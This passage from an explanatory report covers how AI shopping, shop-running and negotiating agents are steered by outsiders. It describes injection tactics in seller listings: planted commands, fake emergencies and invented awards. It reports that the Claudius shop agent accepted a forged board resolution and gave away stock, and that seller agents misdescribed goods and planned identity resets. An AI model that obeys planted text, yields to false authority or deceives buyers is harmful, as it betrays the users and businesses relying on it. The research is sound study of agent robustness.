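Suppose the delivery program's real utility values are 0 for the first purchase and 50 for the second. With both values of λ at 1, the test allows the two utilities to differ by 20 to 80, so the real utility function passes each inequality with 30 to spare. The program could hide its utility function better by changing its purchases until the function passed with only a little to spare.

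*How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) turns this into an optimisation problem. The radar chooses a fraction η between 0 and 1, then looks for the responses that reduce the margin by at least that fraction while losing the least utility. With η = 0.5, the delivery program's margin would have to fall from 30 to 15 or less. With η = 0, the radar responds normally, and with η = 1 it hides its utility function as fully as the method allows.

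The researchers tested this in simulations with 50 probes. The radar lost more performance as η increased, and the loss depended on what it was optimising. For the same η, a radar whose utility was a sum of squares had to change its responses by about a tenth as much as one whose utility was a sum of square roots. The researchers conclude that a radar can hide a great deal about its objective with a small loss in performance, but an operator would need to calculate the loss for its own system.

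They also considered an observer that measures the radar's responses imperfectly and uses a statistical test to decide whether the radar is maximising anything. The radar can then choose responses that make the test more likely to be wrong. If it puts hiding above everything else, it responds the same way to every probe and loses the most performance. The delivery program could do the same by repeating its first purchase on day 2, which would lose it 50 units of utility.

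A system whose objective is public may still have a constraint worth hiding. A carrier might know that a dispatcher wants the lowest price and still want to find out the most it will pay. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how an observer that knows a system's utility function can infer a hidden limit from its choices. Their defence is for the system to act as if its limits were slightly different, which means breaking the real ones. That may be acceptable for a spending target, but not for a safety limit.

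These defences assume that the observer does not know about the masking. An observer that did know could allow for it, a case Pattanayak and colleagues leave to future work. In simulations, they measured how well the radar hid its utility function or its limits, but did not test whether this would reduce the damage a jammer does. The no-regret learner that always plays Right hides its payoffs while giving up almost nothing, but only because its designer knows how the attacker will play.

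## AI agents that shop and run shops

Hiding the objective would protect an AI agent less than it protects a radar, because outsiders can also steer the agent through its *dispositions*, which are tendencies that its language model learned in training and that nobody wrote into its instructions. An agent told to make a profit or find the best product for a user may also try to please whoever is writing to it, trust credentials, or take the first good offer.

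Suppose a user tells an agent to buy the cheapest printer with at least four stars. A seller that knows this can cut the price of its printer and recover the money on ink. Without knowing the instruction, a seller can still add "recommended by office experts" to its listing and hope that the model favours such claims. The second tactic has a practical advantage because instructions differ from user to user and may be private, while agents that run on the same model share many of its tendencies, which a seller can study by testing the model.

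### Anthropic's office shop

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, which used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes its instructions, which were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

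Customers found they could get lower prices from Claudius by asking. They talked it into issuing discount codes, which other customers used to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee's joke request for a tungsten cube led to a run of orders for metal objects, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the objects cost. The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

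A profitable offer was less successful. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Anyone who expected Claudius to follow its instruction to make a profit would have mispredicted both its discounts and its response to this offer.

Correcting the agent had little lasting effect. An employee questioned Claudius's 25% staff discount, since 99% of its customers were staff. A discount of that size loses money on any item marked up by less than a third. Claudius agreed with the employee and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That fits what happened, but Anthropic did not test it by running the shop with a differently trained model.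 Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions.

### Procedures and a supervising agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and better tools that let Claudius see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic counts these procedures among the most effective changes. Prices rose, waits grew longer, and the shop largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin. Researching the price first also limits steering, because a persuasive customer can't change what a supplier charges.

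Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each gives up the whole price of an item, as much as five 20% discounts. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive, which used the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

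Several things changed at once, so the results don't show how much each one helped. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, and employees were getting tired of asking for them.

Some employees then tried other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price. If onions had risen to 80 cents, the shop would have owed $60. Both agents were ready to proceed until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. Claudius believed the claim and eventually announced that a member of staff had become the shop's actual chief executive.

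### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom trial

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the arrangements from both phases. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5*, the newsroom's shop lost more than $1,000 within three weeks. The reporters persuaded Claudius to set every price to zero, and it gave away nearly all its stock. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and ordered a live fish. Adding Seymour Cash did not stop the losses. The staff faked a board resolution, and both agents accepted it. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that the team ended the trial after three weeks.

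The fake resolution relied on the agents readily believing a claim of authority. A phone call to a board member would have exposed it, but adding a second agent that was just as ready to believe the claim gave no protection. Customers in both offices were looking for weaknesses and risked little by doing so, so these trials are a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would try the same things. The findings matter outside those offices because the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafés within a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

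### A simulated market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that bought for customers in a simulated market where other agents sold for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A buying agent could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. Its instructions were to find a business that met all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price.

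The researchers measured each purchase by

customer's benefit = value × fit − price

A purchase that meets every requirement has a value of twice the average price of its items, and any other purchase has a value of 0. The customer's benefit is that value minus the price paid. Suppose a meal costs 10 on average and the customer wants outdoor seating. A restaurant that has it and charges 9 gives a benefit of 11, while one that lacks it and charges 8 gives −8. When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit, so these agents could do the task.

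In a separate test, one business put manipulative text in its description. It used five tactics:

- invented awards and certificates
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- warnings that rivals might cause food poisoning
- a planted command to choose this business
- a fake emergency message that accused named rivals of fraud or contamination

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it, although a fake emergency had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate. Planted commands often made them send all their payments to the manipulator, and the two open models were particularly vulnerable to false claims about awards and popularity.

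Every model favored the first offer it received, which a seller could exploit without lying. The agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had ignored the false claims, took the first offer every time in some conditions. The researchers estimate that responding first gave a business a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant could therefore gain more by responding faster than by lowering its price, even though the agents had instructions to look for the lowest price.

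This habit probably also explains part of why customers benefited less when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Their total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses, and a longer list made it more likely that the first offer would come from a poor match.

### Price, rating, order and wording

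Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, isolated the effects of particular features, whereas the market simulation let many things vary together. Their tool, ABxLab, alters web pages before an agent reads them. In more than 80,000 trials, 17 models chose between two similar products in an imitation online shop. Some pages carried a *nudge*, a line such as "This product is a best seller!" For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each.

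The table gives results for some of the models. A figure of 20 means that a feature made the agent 20 percentage points more likely to choose the product.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, with equal prices and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
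| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

Most agents seemed to look at ratings first and use price to break ties. When two products had equal ratings, GPT-5's preference for the cheaper one rose from 24.5 to 75.5 points. Whether the products differed mattered more than how much they differed, and even doubling one product's price had only a modest effect. A seller with a slightly better rating might therefore be able to charge considerably more.

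The strongest nudge was a claim that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had made the item its top pick. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came next, but that offer has real value to a shopper, so an agent that responds to it may be doing its job.

Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models information about the user's preferences or budget. A claimed endorsement had almost no effect when the user distrusted expert recommendations, but when the user valued them highly, the agents nearly always followed the endorsement and largely ignored price and rating. When the user had a tight budget, the agents chose mainly on price.

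A seller that knew a shopping agent's objective could gain a lot. It could add an endorsement for a shopper who wants one and cut its price for a shopper on a budget. The sellers in these trials did not have that information, unlike the negotiators in some bargaining experiments. Stating a preference helps protect the user against some cues but makes the agent's response to others easier to predict.

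### What a sentence is worth in money

A choice rate can't rise above 100%, so it doesn't distinguish a strong cue from a very strong one. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this in October 2026 by raising the price of the product that carried the cue. Let S(g) be the share of trials in which an agent chooses that product when it costs g per cent more than an otherwise equivalent rival. The cue's *price-equivalent* is

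the lowest g at which S(g) is ½ or less

Suppose an agent chooses the product 60% of the time at a premium of 12%, and 40% of the time at 18%. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at a premium of 15%, which is the price-equivalent. Each cue appeared equally often on each product and in each position, so a habit of choosing the first product did not count as an effect of the cue.

With GPT-4o, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on $130 headphones. The warning "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of choices at equal prices but was worth only 1.6% of the price. Saying that nine in ten buyers keep a product, while the rival's listing said that one in ten return theirs, won only 72% of choices at equal prices but was worth 22.3%. A seller that compared these last two messages only at equal prices would have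 chosen the stock warning, even though it was worth less.

The next table compares models on headphones. Jev is the decision model from the earlier experiments on confidence gates.

| Cue | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
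| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Nine in ten keep it | 22.3% | 7.6% | 9.3% | 0% | 0% |

A cue's price-equivalent can be low because the cue has little pull or because the model is very sensitive to price. In a simple model of choice, the price-equivalent equals the cue's pull divided by the agent's sensitivity to price. A pull of 2 is worth 20% if each percentage point of price subtracts 0.1, but only 4% if it subtracts 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored expert-recommended products when prices were equal but gave them up for a small saving. At the other extreme, Amazon's Nova Micro still chose a product with a popularity claim at more than double the price, mainly because it barely responded to price.

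The content of the claim also mattered. For GPT-4o, a recommendation from "coffee experts" was worth 21.6% on a coffee machine, while one from "audio experts" was worth 1.9%. Buecheler and colleagues don't treat every such response as a mistake, since a true statement about popularity may be informative. Their estimates come from six pairs of products in each of two categories, and rewording the question to the agent changed the estimates for strong cues by up to about 8 percentage points. The ranking of cues for a given model is therefore more dependable than the exact percentages.

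Almost every shopper wants a good product at a low price, so knowing which model a shopper uses could be more useful to a seller than knowing that goal.

### Seller agents that exploit ratings

In the shopping experiments, researchers wrote the manipulative text. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (May 2026), Lei, Nguyen and colleagues examined whether seller agents would mislead buyers without being told to. GPT-4o ran both the sellers and the buyers in their simulation. Each seller privately chose the quality of its goods and what quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, and learned the true quality after paying.

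The platform fixed the prices, so sellers could not compete by cutting them. An honest sale earned a seller $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one. Selling a low-quality item as a high-quality one earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. Bad ratings were the only penalty, and they appeared after a delay.

Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. In every run, all of them planned to exploit the end of the game, when future ratings would no longer matter. About 63% intended to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, and 43% intended to exploit the early rounds, before buyers had seen any ratings. The questions may have suggested some of these tricks to agents that would not have thought of them by themselves. But the sellers did go on to deceive buyers, misdescribing an average of 46 items among 357 sales per run, or 13%.

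The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, called a *warrant*. For an item advertised as high-quality, the deposit was $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if it was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability q, a dishonest seller that posts a warrant earns an average of

6 − 8q

This is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale whenever q is above one quarter. With warrants available, misdescribed items fell to 14 of 462 sales (3%). Average seller profit per run rose from 1,234 to 1,625, and the buyers' total benefit nearly doubled.

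The warrants changed how much sellers earned from deception without changing their objective. They worked less well when the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war. Sellers then misdescribed 8.0 items per run, compared with 9.8 under ratings alone. Letting sellers message each other may also have reduced deception, since ratings-only markets with messages had far fewer misdescribed items than the market without them. The experiment used one fairly old model and only five runs per condition, and its payoffs made cheating the most profitable choice under ratings alone. It shows that seller agents can find gaps in a rating system, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in a real shop.

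### How far the results hold for newer models

More capable models seem not to have the crudest weakness, a fixed preference for one position in a list. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels in 3,600 tasks. Five small or weak models chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever ordered the list would control their bookings. More capable models tended to respond consistently to price and quality.

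Consistency also makes an agent's choices easier to anticipate. Given the same choices between two hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393. At a typical rate of $250, GPT-5.4 would pay about $11 more for an extra tenth of a point in the review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay about $50. A hotel that could tell which model was booking could decide whether to focus on its price or its reviews. Kireyev measured these preferences but did not test a hotel that tried to exploit them.

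Extra reasoning doesn't remove the influence of page design. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) ran 3,600 agents through an imitation grocery shop, where each agent picked one product from each of six categories. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. With more reasoning, the agents were less affected by a default option, mainly in the larger models, but more affected by a social-influence message, mainly in the smaller ones. An operator who increased a small model's reasoning to protect it could therefore make it easier to steer with claims about other shoppers.

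The gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the price audit suggests that newer models don't all treat credentials alike. The bias towards early offers is harder to judge, because these later tests varied a page's layout or content rather than how quickly sellers replied. They also didn't include the strongest models on sale in late 2026, and no one has repeated the office shop trials under controlled conditions, changing only the model.

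## Experiments that tell one negotiator what the other wants

Sellers in the shopping experiments could sway agents without knowing what each shopper wanted. In bargaining experiments, researchers can test how much that knowledge helps by giving it to only one side. The informed side doesn't have to infer its opponent's payoffs from behaviour, which can be impossible with some learning algorithms.

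### What bargaining theory predicts

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $2 for a bag of rice and a seller would accept as little as $1. Economists call these limits *reservation prices*, and the $1 between them is the *surplus* that the two can share. At a price of $1.50, each gains 50 cents.

If only the seller knows both limits, it can ask for $1.95 and refuse to go lower. The buyer is better off paying than leaving with nothing, so the seller gets 95% of the surplus. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) traces this prediction to economic models from the 1980s, in which the informed side gets most of the surplus through a take-it-or-leave-it offer or a strategic delay.

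A small calculation shows how much the knowledge could be worth. Suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $1 to $2, and can make a single offer at price p. The buyer accepts with probability 2 − p, so the seller's expected gain is

(p − 1) × (2 − p)

The seller earns the most on average, 25 cents, at a price of $1.50. If it knew the buyer's limit, it could charge just below that limit every time and earn almost 50 cents on average.

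Both sellers know the buyer's objective, which is to pay as little as possible. The extra 25 cents comes from knowing the buyer's limit and being able to make a final offer.

### When knowing less paid better

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested the prediction with five language models bargaining over cheap groceries. In each negotiation, the same model played both buyer and seller. In each of up to six rounds, the two sides simultaneously named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they had not agreed by the end, both got nothing.

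An informed agent knew the other side's exact limit, while an uninformed one knew only the range it was drawn from. For rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a profitable deal always existed. The researchers ran 80 trials for each model in each of four conditions: both sides informed, neither informed, only the buyer informed, and only the seller informed.

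The table shows how a side's share of the surplus changed when it alone learned the other's limit.

| Model | Seller, neither side informed | Seller, only seller informed | Buyer, neither side informed | Buyer, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3% | 28.7% | 52.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.8% | 28.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 32.7% | 49.0% | 36.9% |
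| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6% | 41.7% | 40.4% | 34.5% |

The informed side did worse in every case. When only the Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller was informed, the buyer got 70.1% of the surplus and the seller got about 29%. The remaining 1.2% was lost because one of the 80 negotiations ended without a deal.

The opening offers explain much of this. Suppose the seller's limit is $1.60 and the buyer's is $2.60. When both sides were informed, each typically opened by demanding 88% of the surplus, so the seller would ask for $2.48 and the buyer would offer $1.72. Equal concessions from there lead to $2.10, an even split. An uninformed buyer typically opened about a fifth of the way up the seller's possible range, here $1.38, which is below the seller's limit. The informed seller asked for slightly less, about $2.42. Equal concessions then lead to $1.90, which gives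 the seller only 30% of the surplus.

About two-thirds of uninformed agents' opening offers were beyond the other side's limit, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides were informed. The uninformed agents later conceded more than usual but still finished ahead because their opening offers were so extreme. Their ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position. The informed agents also conceded more than usual, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest they settled because they knew a deal was possible.

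Informed agents did try to mislead. A seller that would have accepted $1.29, for example, called $1.95 a fair price. But such claims did not get informed agents a larger share. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed side still did better, although the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half.

### Training a small model for profit

None of these models had special training in bargaining, and the personalities in their instructions may have made them bargain less hard. The rice seller, for instance, aimed for "a modest profit". The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. They trained one version as a seller that knew the buyer's limit, and another as a buyer that knew the seller's. Each bargained against an untrained copy that did not know the trained version's limit.

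The next table gives shares of the surplus in completed deals, using one of the two training methods they tried.

| Agent | Neither side informed | Only this agent informed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained seller | 66% | 61% |
| Trained seller | 94% | 94% |
| Untrained buyer | 34% | 31% |
| Trained buyer | 48% | 65% |

Training taught the buyer to profit from what it was told about the seller. The trained seller got an even larger share, but its share was the same whether or not it was told the buyer's limit. It had learned to demand a high price, and the untrained buyer gave in.

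With the other training method, the seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The seller also lost deals by bargaining so aggressively. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 points with the method in the table.

### A car sale with ten terms

When price is the only issue, there is little to learn about what the other side wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studied a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty, model and colour. Each side had a private objective that weighted every term, and the weights changed from trial to trial. An informed agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

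Such a list should help both sides find good trades and help the informed side gain more from them. Suppose an extended warranty raises the buyer's score on its own objective by 0.20 and lowers the seller's score on its own objective by 0.05. A seller that knows this can offer the warranty in return for a price rise that lowers the buyer's score by 0.15 and raises the seller's by 0.15. The seller ends up 0.10 better off and the buyer 0.05.

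The researchers ran 100 trials per condition with the model Qwen3-235B playing both sides. A result of 0 is the point at which a side would walk away, and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Negotiations with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
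| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. Telling only the buyer what the seller wanted made almost no difference.

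The agents had absorbed the information. Cosentino and colleagues checked the reasoning the model wrote before each offer against the other side's five most important terms. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' statements about what the seller wanted were correct. Informed sellers' accuracy rose more slowly.

But the agents rarely asked for enough in return. When an agent conceded something it believed the other side wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own priorities or lost ground on them, and the informed side tended to make the worst trades. Sellers often conceded on the model or interior, yet the final price was within $1,000 of the price when buyers conceded instead. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

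The researchers then made both agents state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Deals came no closer to the best available trades, and among informed pairs, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

### A scripted opponent

When one model plays both sides, the informed agent could do poorly because it bargains badly or because its opponent bargains hard. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem with TERMS-Bench, a test in which 13 agents each bargained over a price with the same scripted program. Equations set the program's offers and decisions, and a language model only put them into words.

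Twelve of the 13 agents reached a deal in at least 95% of the cases where one was possible, but their average share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, got 19%. All 13 earned less when the program's messages honestly reflected how tough it was than when they were neutral. The agents conceded too much to a friendly tone and reacted badly to pressure.

In a further test without messages, the researchers gave two models more and more information about the program.

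| What the agent knew about the program | GPT-5's share of the surplus | GPT-4o-mini's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the rules of the game | 55.8% | 20.1% |
| The equations behind its decisions | 61.0% | 16.5% |
| Also its general type of behaviour | 60.8% | 14.1% |
| Also its urgency and toughness | 63.6% | 14.5% |
| Also its exact limit | 96.7% | 18.2% |

GPT-5 could use the limit almost perfectly, so the poor results of informed agents in the grocery experiment do not generalize to every model and opponent. The equations for the program's decision rule added only about 5 percentage points when given without the numbers to put into them. GPT-4o-mini did no better even when given the exact limit, although it correctly reported that limit when asked.

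The opponent probably explains part of the difference from the grocery experiment. The scripted program never walked away from an offer within its limit, so an agent could safely make offers just inside that limit. But an uninformed language model opened with an extreme demand and moved the price in its favour.

Better instructions also raised GPT-5's average score, from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38% of the gap to a fully informed reference strategy. The score also rewarded walking away when no profitable deal existed. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the instructions, without telling GPT-5 anything about its current opponent. The improved instructions told it to open aggressively and make small concessions, much as the uninformed agents had done in the grocery experiment.

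### Later models and the power to make the final offer

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They told each agent to maximise its own gain. In the shortest bargaining game, one side named a price and the other could only accept or reject it, as in the theory.

Telling only the seller the buyer's exact limit raised the seller's average gain with all ten models when the seller named the price. When the buyer named the price, the same information left the seller's gain unchanged or lower with nine of the ten. A seller that can only accept or reject an offer needs to know only its own costs, so the buyer's limit doesn't help it decide.

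The comparison is imperfect because both sides in the baseline knew that a profitable price existed, whereas the uninformed buyer in these tests did not. In longer negotiations, the value of being the only informed side varied more between models.

The informed side also did better in an auction where three buyers and three sellers submitted prices at the same time. The auction paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a pair traded if the bid was high enough. With all four models tested, sellers got a larger share of the gains when only they knew everyone's exact values and costs, and a smaller share when only buyers did. The auction had only one round, so no one could pull the price towards a tough opening offer.

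Giving everyone exact information could prevent trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80, it costs the seller 30, and both know this. If the seller asks for 75 and the buyer offers 35, they miss a trade that would have gained them 50 in total. In the main auction experiment, replacing rankings of values and costs with exact figures cut Claude Opus 5.5's total gains from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%.

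Unlike the agents in the car sale, some newer models exploited detailed knowledge of the other side's preferences. In another experiment, two agents traded goods that they valued differently. The researchers told both agents either each other's exact values or only how the other ranked the goods. In markets that gave the second agent more room to exploit the first, GPT-6 Sol was more than twice as likely with exact values to make counteroffers that benefited the proposer but reduced the combined gain. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum combined gain, while the first agent's fell by 22.5% of it. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both agents gained more when they knew the exact values.

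Newer models therefore need no special training to profit from knowing what an opponent wants, at least when the rules favour them or the opponent is predictable. Erdogan and colleagues ran all their models at low reasoning effort, and in their tests of one-sided knowledge each model negotiated with a copy of itself. An attacker with a stronger model, or one trained to exploit a particular opponent, might gain more.

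## Whether keeping the rules secret protects a system

An operator may want to tell outsiders as little as possible if an informed opponent can get a better deal. Secrecy can weaken an attack, as it did in the router experiments. But JPMorgan's traders and the Norwegian day traders didn't need to see any code to work out how their targets would respond.

Outsiders can also pool what they learn. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention the secret formula behind SCHUFA, a German credit score. A campaign in Germany collected data from the public to try to reconstruct the formula. Secrecy also hurts honest people, because they can't tell what the system requires of them.

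### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should have to stay secret. This became known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The principle works because any of billions of keys would protect a message equally well, so users can replace a key that leaks.

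A lender's scoring rule is harder to replace than a cipher's key because the rule has to predict who will default. It might count late payments because people who pay late are more likely to default, and a new rule that ignored late payments would make worse predictions. The rule is also harder to keep secret. Each approval or refusal reveals something about it, whereas a good cipher reveals almost nothing about its key in normal use, so the lender should expect its rule to leak.

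Some systems have an arbitrary part that can work like a secret key. To remedy overloaded hash tables, Crosby and Wallach proposed choosing the hash function at random, since many functions spread items equally well. Similarly, a lender could announce that it phones the employers of one applicant in ten and keep secret only which applicants it will check.

### Gaming a published threshold

Researchers who study *strategic classification* look for rules that work even when everyone knows them. In the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, a lender commits to a rule for approving loans, and applicants then game it by changing their details, such as by opening extra credit cards. They do this if approval is worth more to them than the expense or effort of the change. In the model, these changes don't make anyone more likely to repay.

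Suppose approval is worth 1 to an applicant and each added point on a credit score costs 0.02, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 50 points to be approved. Suppose also that 1,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly from 500 to 700, and only those at 600 or above would repay.

| Published threshold | Approvals | Wrong decisions | Who pays to raise their score |
|---|---|---|---|
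| 600 | 750 | 250 | Applicants from 550 to 599, who would not repay |
| 650 | 500 | 0 | Applicants from 600 to 649, who would repay |

The higher threshold restores the selection the lender wanted, but deserving applicants with true scores below 650 now have to pay to reach it. An applicant with a true score of 640 pays 0.20, and one with 610 pays 0.80. These 250 applicants spend about 125 in total, and the lender's only gain from that spending is the ability to tell them apart from the others.

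Setting a robust threshold also requires knowing how much it costs applicants to game their scores. If half the applicants at every score could add points at a cost of 0.01 each, they could raise their scores by 100. A threshold of 650 would then let in 125 people who would not repay. A threshold of 700 would keep them out but turn away 125 who would repay, and any threshold in between would also produce 125 mistakes in total.

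### The price of opacity

A lender might use the robust threshold of 650 and also keep it secret, in the hope of being doubly protected. Ghalme and colleagues studied this combination. Their applicants look at past decisions, form a guess about the rule, and change their details to satisfy that guess. The *price of opacity* is

(error rate when applicants respond to their guess) − (error rate when they respond to the published rule)

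The lender uses the same robust rule in both cases. If the price is positive, the lender makes fewer mistakes by publishing the rule. The table shows the results when applicants misjudge the threshold of 650 by ten points.

| Applicants' belief | What goes wrong | Wrong decisions | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 640 | Applicants from 600 to 639 stop at 640, and those from 640 to 649 think they have already passed | 250 | 25 percentage points |
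| 660 | Applicants from 600 to 609 think approval would cost too much and give up | 50 | 5 percentage points |

A ten-point mistake can therefore make the lender lose every deserving applicant within 50 points of the threshold. Gaming makes the problem worse because applicants cluster just above what they believe the threshold is, which may be just below the real one.

Ghalme and colleagues define the *enlargement set* as everyone whose result depends on whether the rule is hidden or published. They prove that everyone in this set would pass if the rule were published and fail if it were hidden. Some of them deserve to fail, so hiding the rule can correct some mistakes and cause others.

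Hiding a rule is certain to raise the error rate if it changes the results of more than twice as many applicants as the published rule gets wrong. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 5% of applicants, and hiding it changes the result for 12%. At most 5% can be corrections, so at least 7% must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

Keeping the rules secret can also reduce a system's errors. This happened in an artificial population made by mixing two overlapping groups, even when the applicants guessed the rules well.

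Secrecy looks better if the lender has not raised its threshold to allow for gaming. Suppose the threshold is 600 and applicants think it is 590. Those who would not repay raise their scores only to 590 and fail, while everyone who deserves a loan passes without paying anything. If applicants think the threshold is 610, the lender wrongly approves 200 people, compared with 250 when the threshold is public. But this protection disappears once applicants work out the real threshold. Raising the threshold and keeping it secret can each reduce gaming, but doing both may turn away people who would repay.

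### Experiments with hidden rules

Ghalme and colleagues measured how much hiding the rule raises the error rate in two sets of simulations. In the first, each applicant had a single score drawn from a bell curve. When applicants saw only a few past decisions, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points. With about 100 past decisions, applicants could estimate the rule almost perfectly, but hiding it still raised the error rate by about 30 percentage points.

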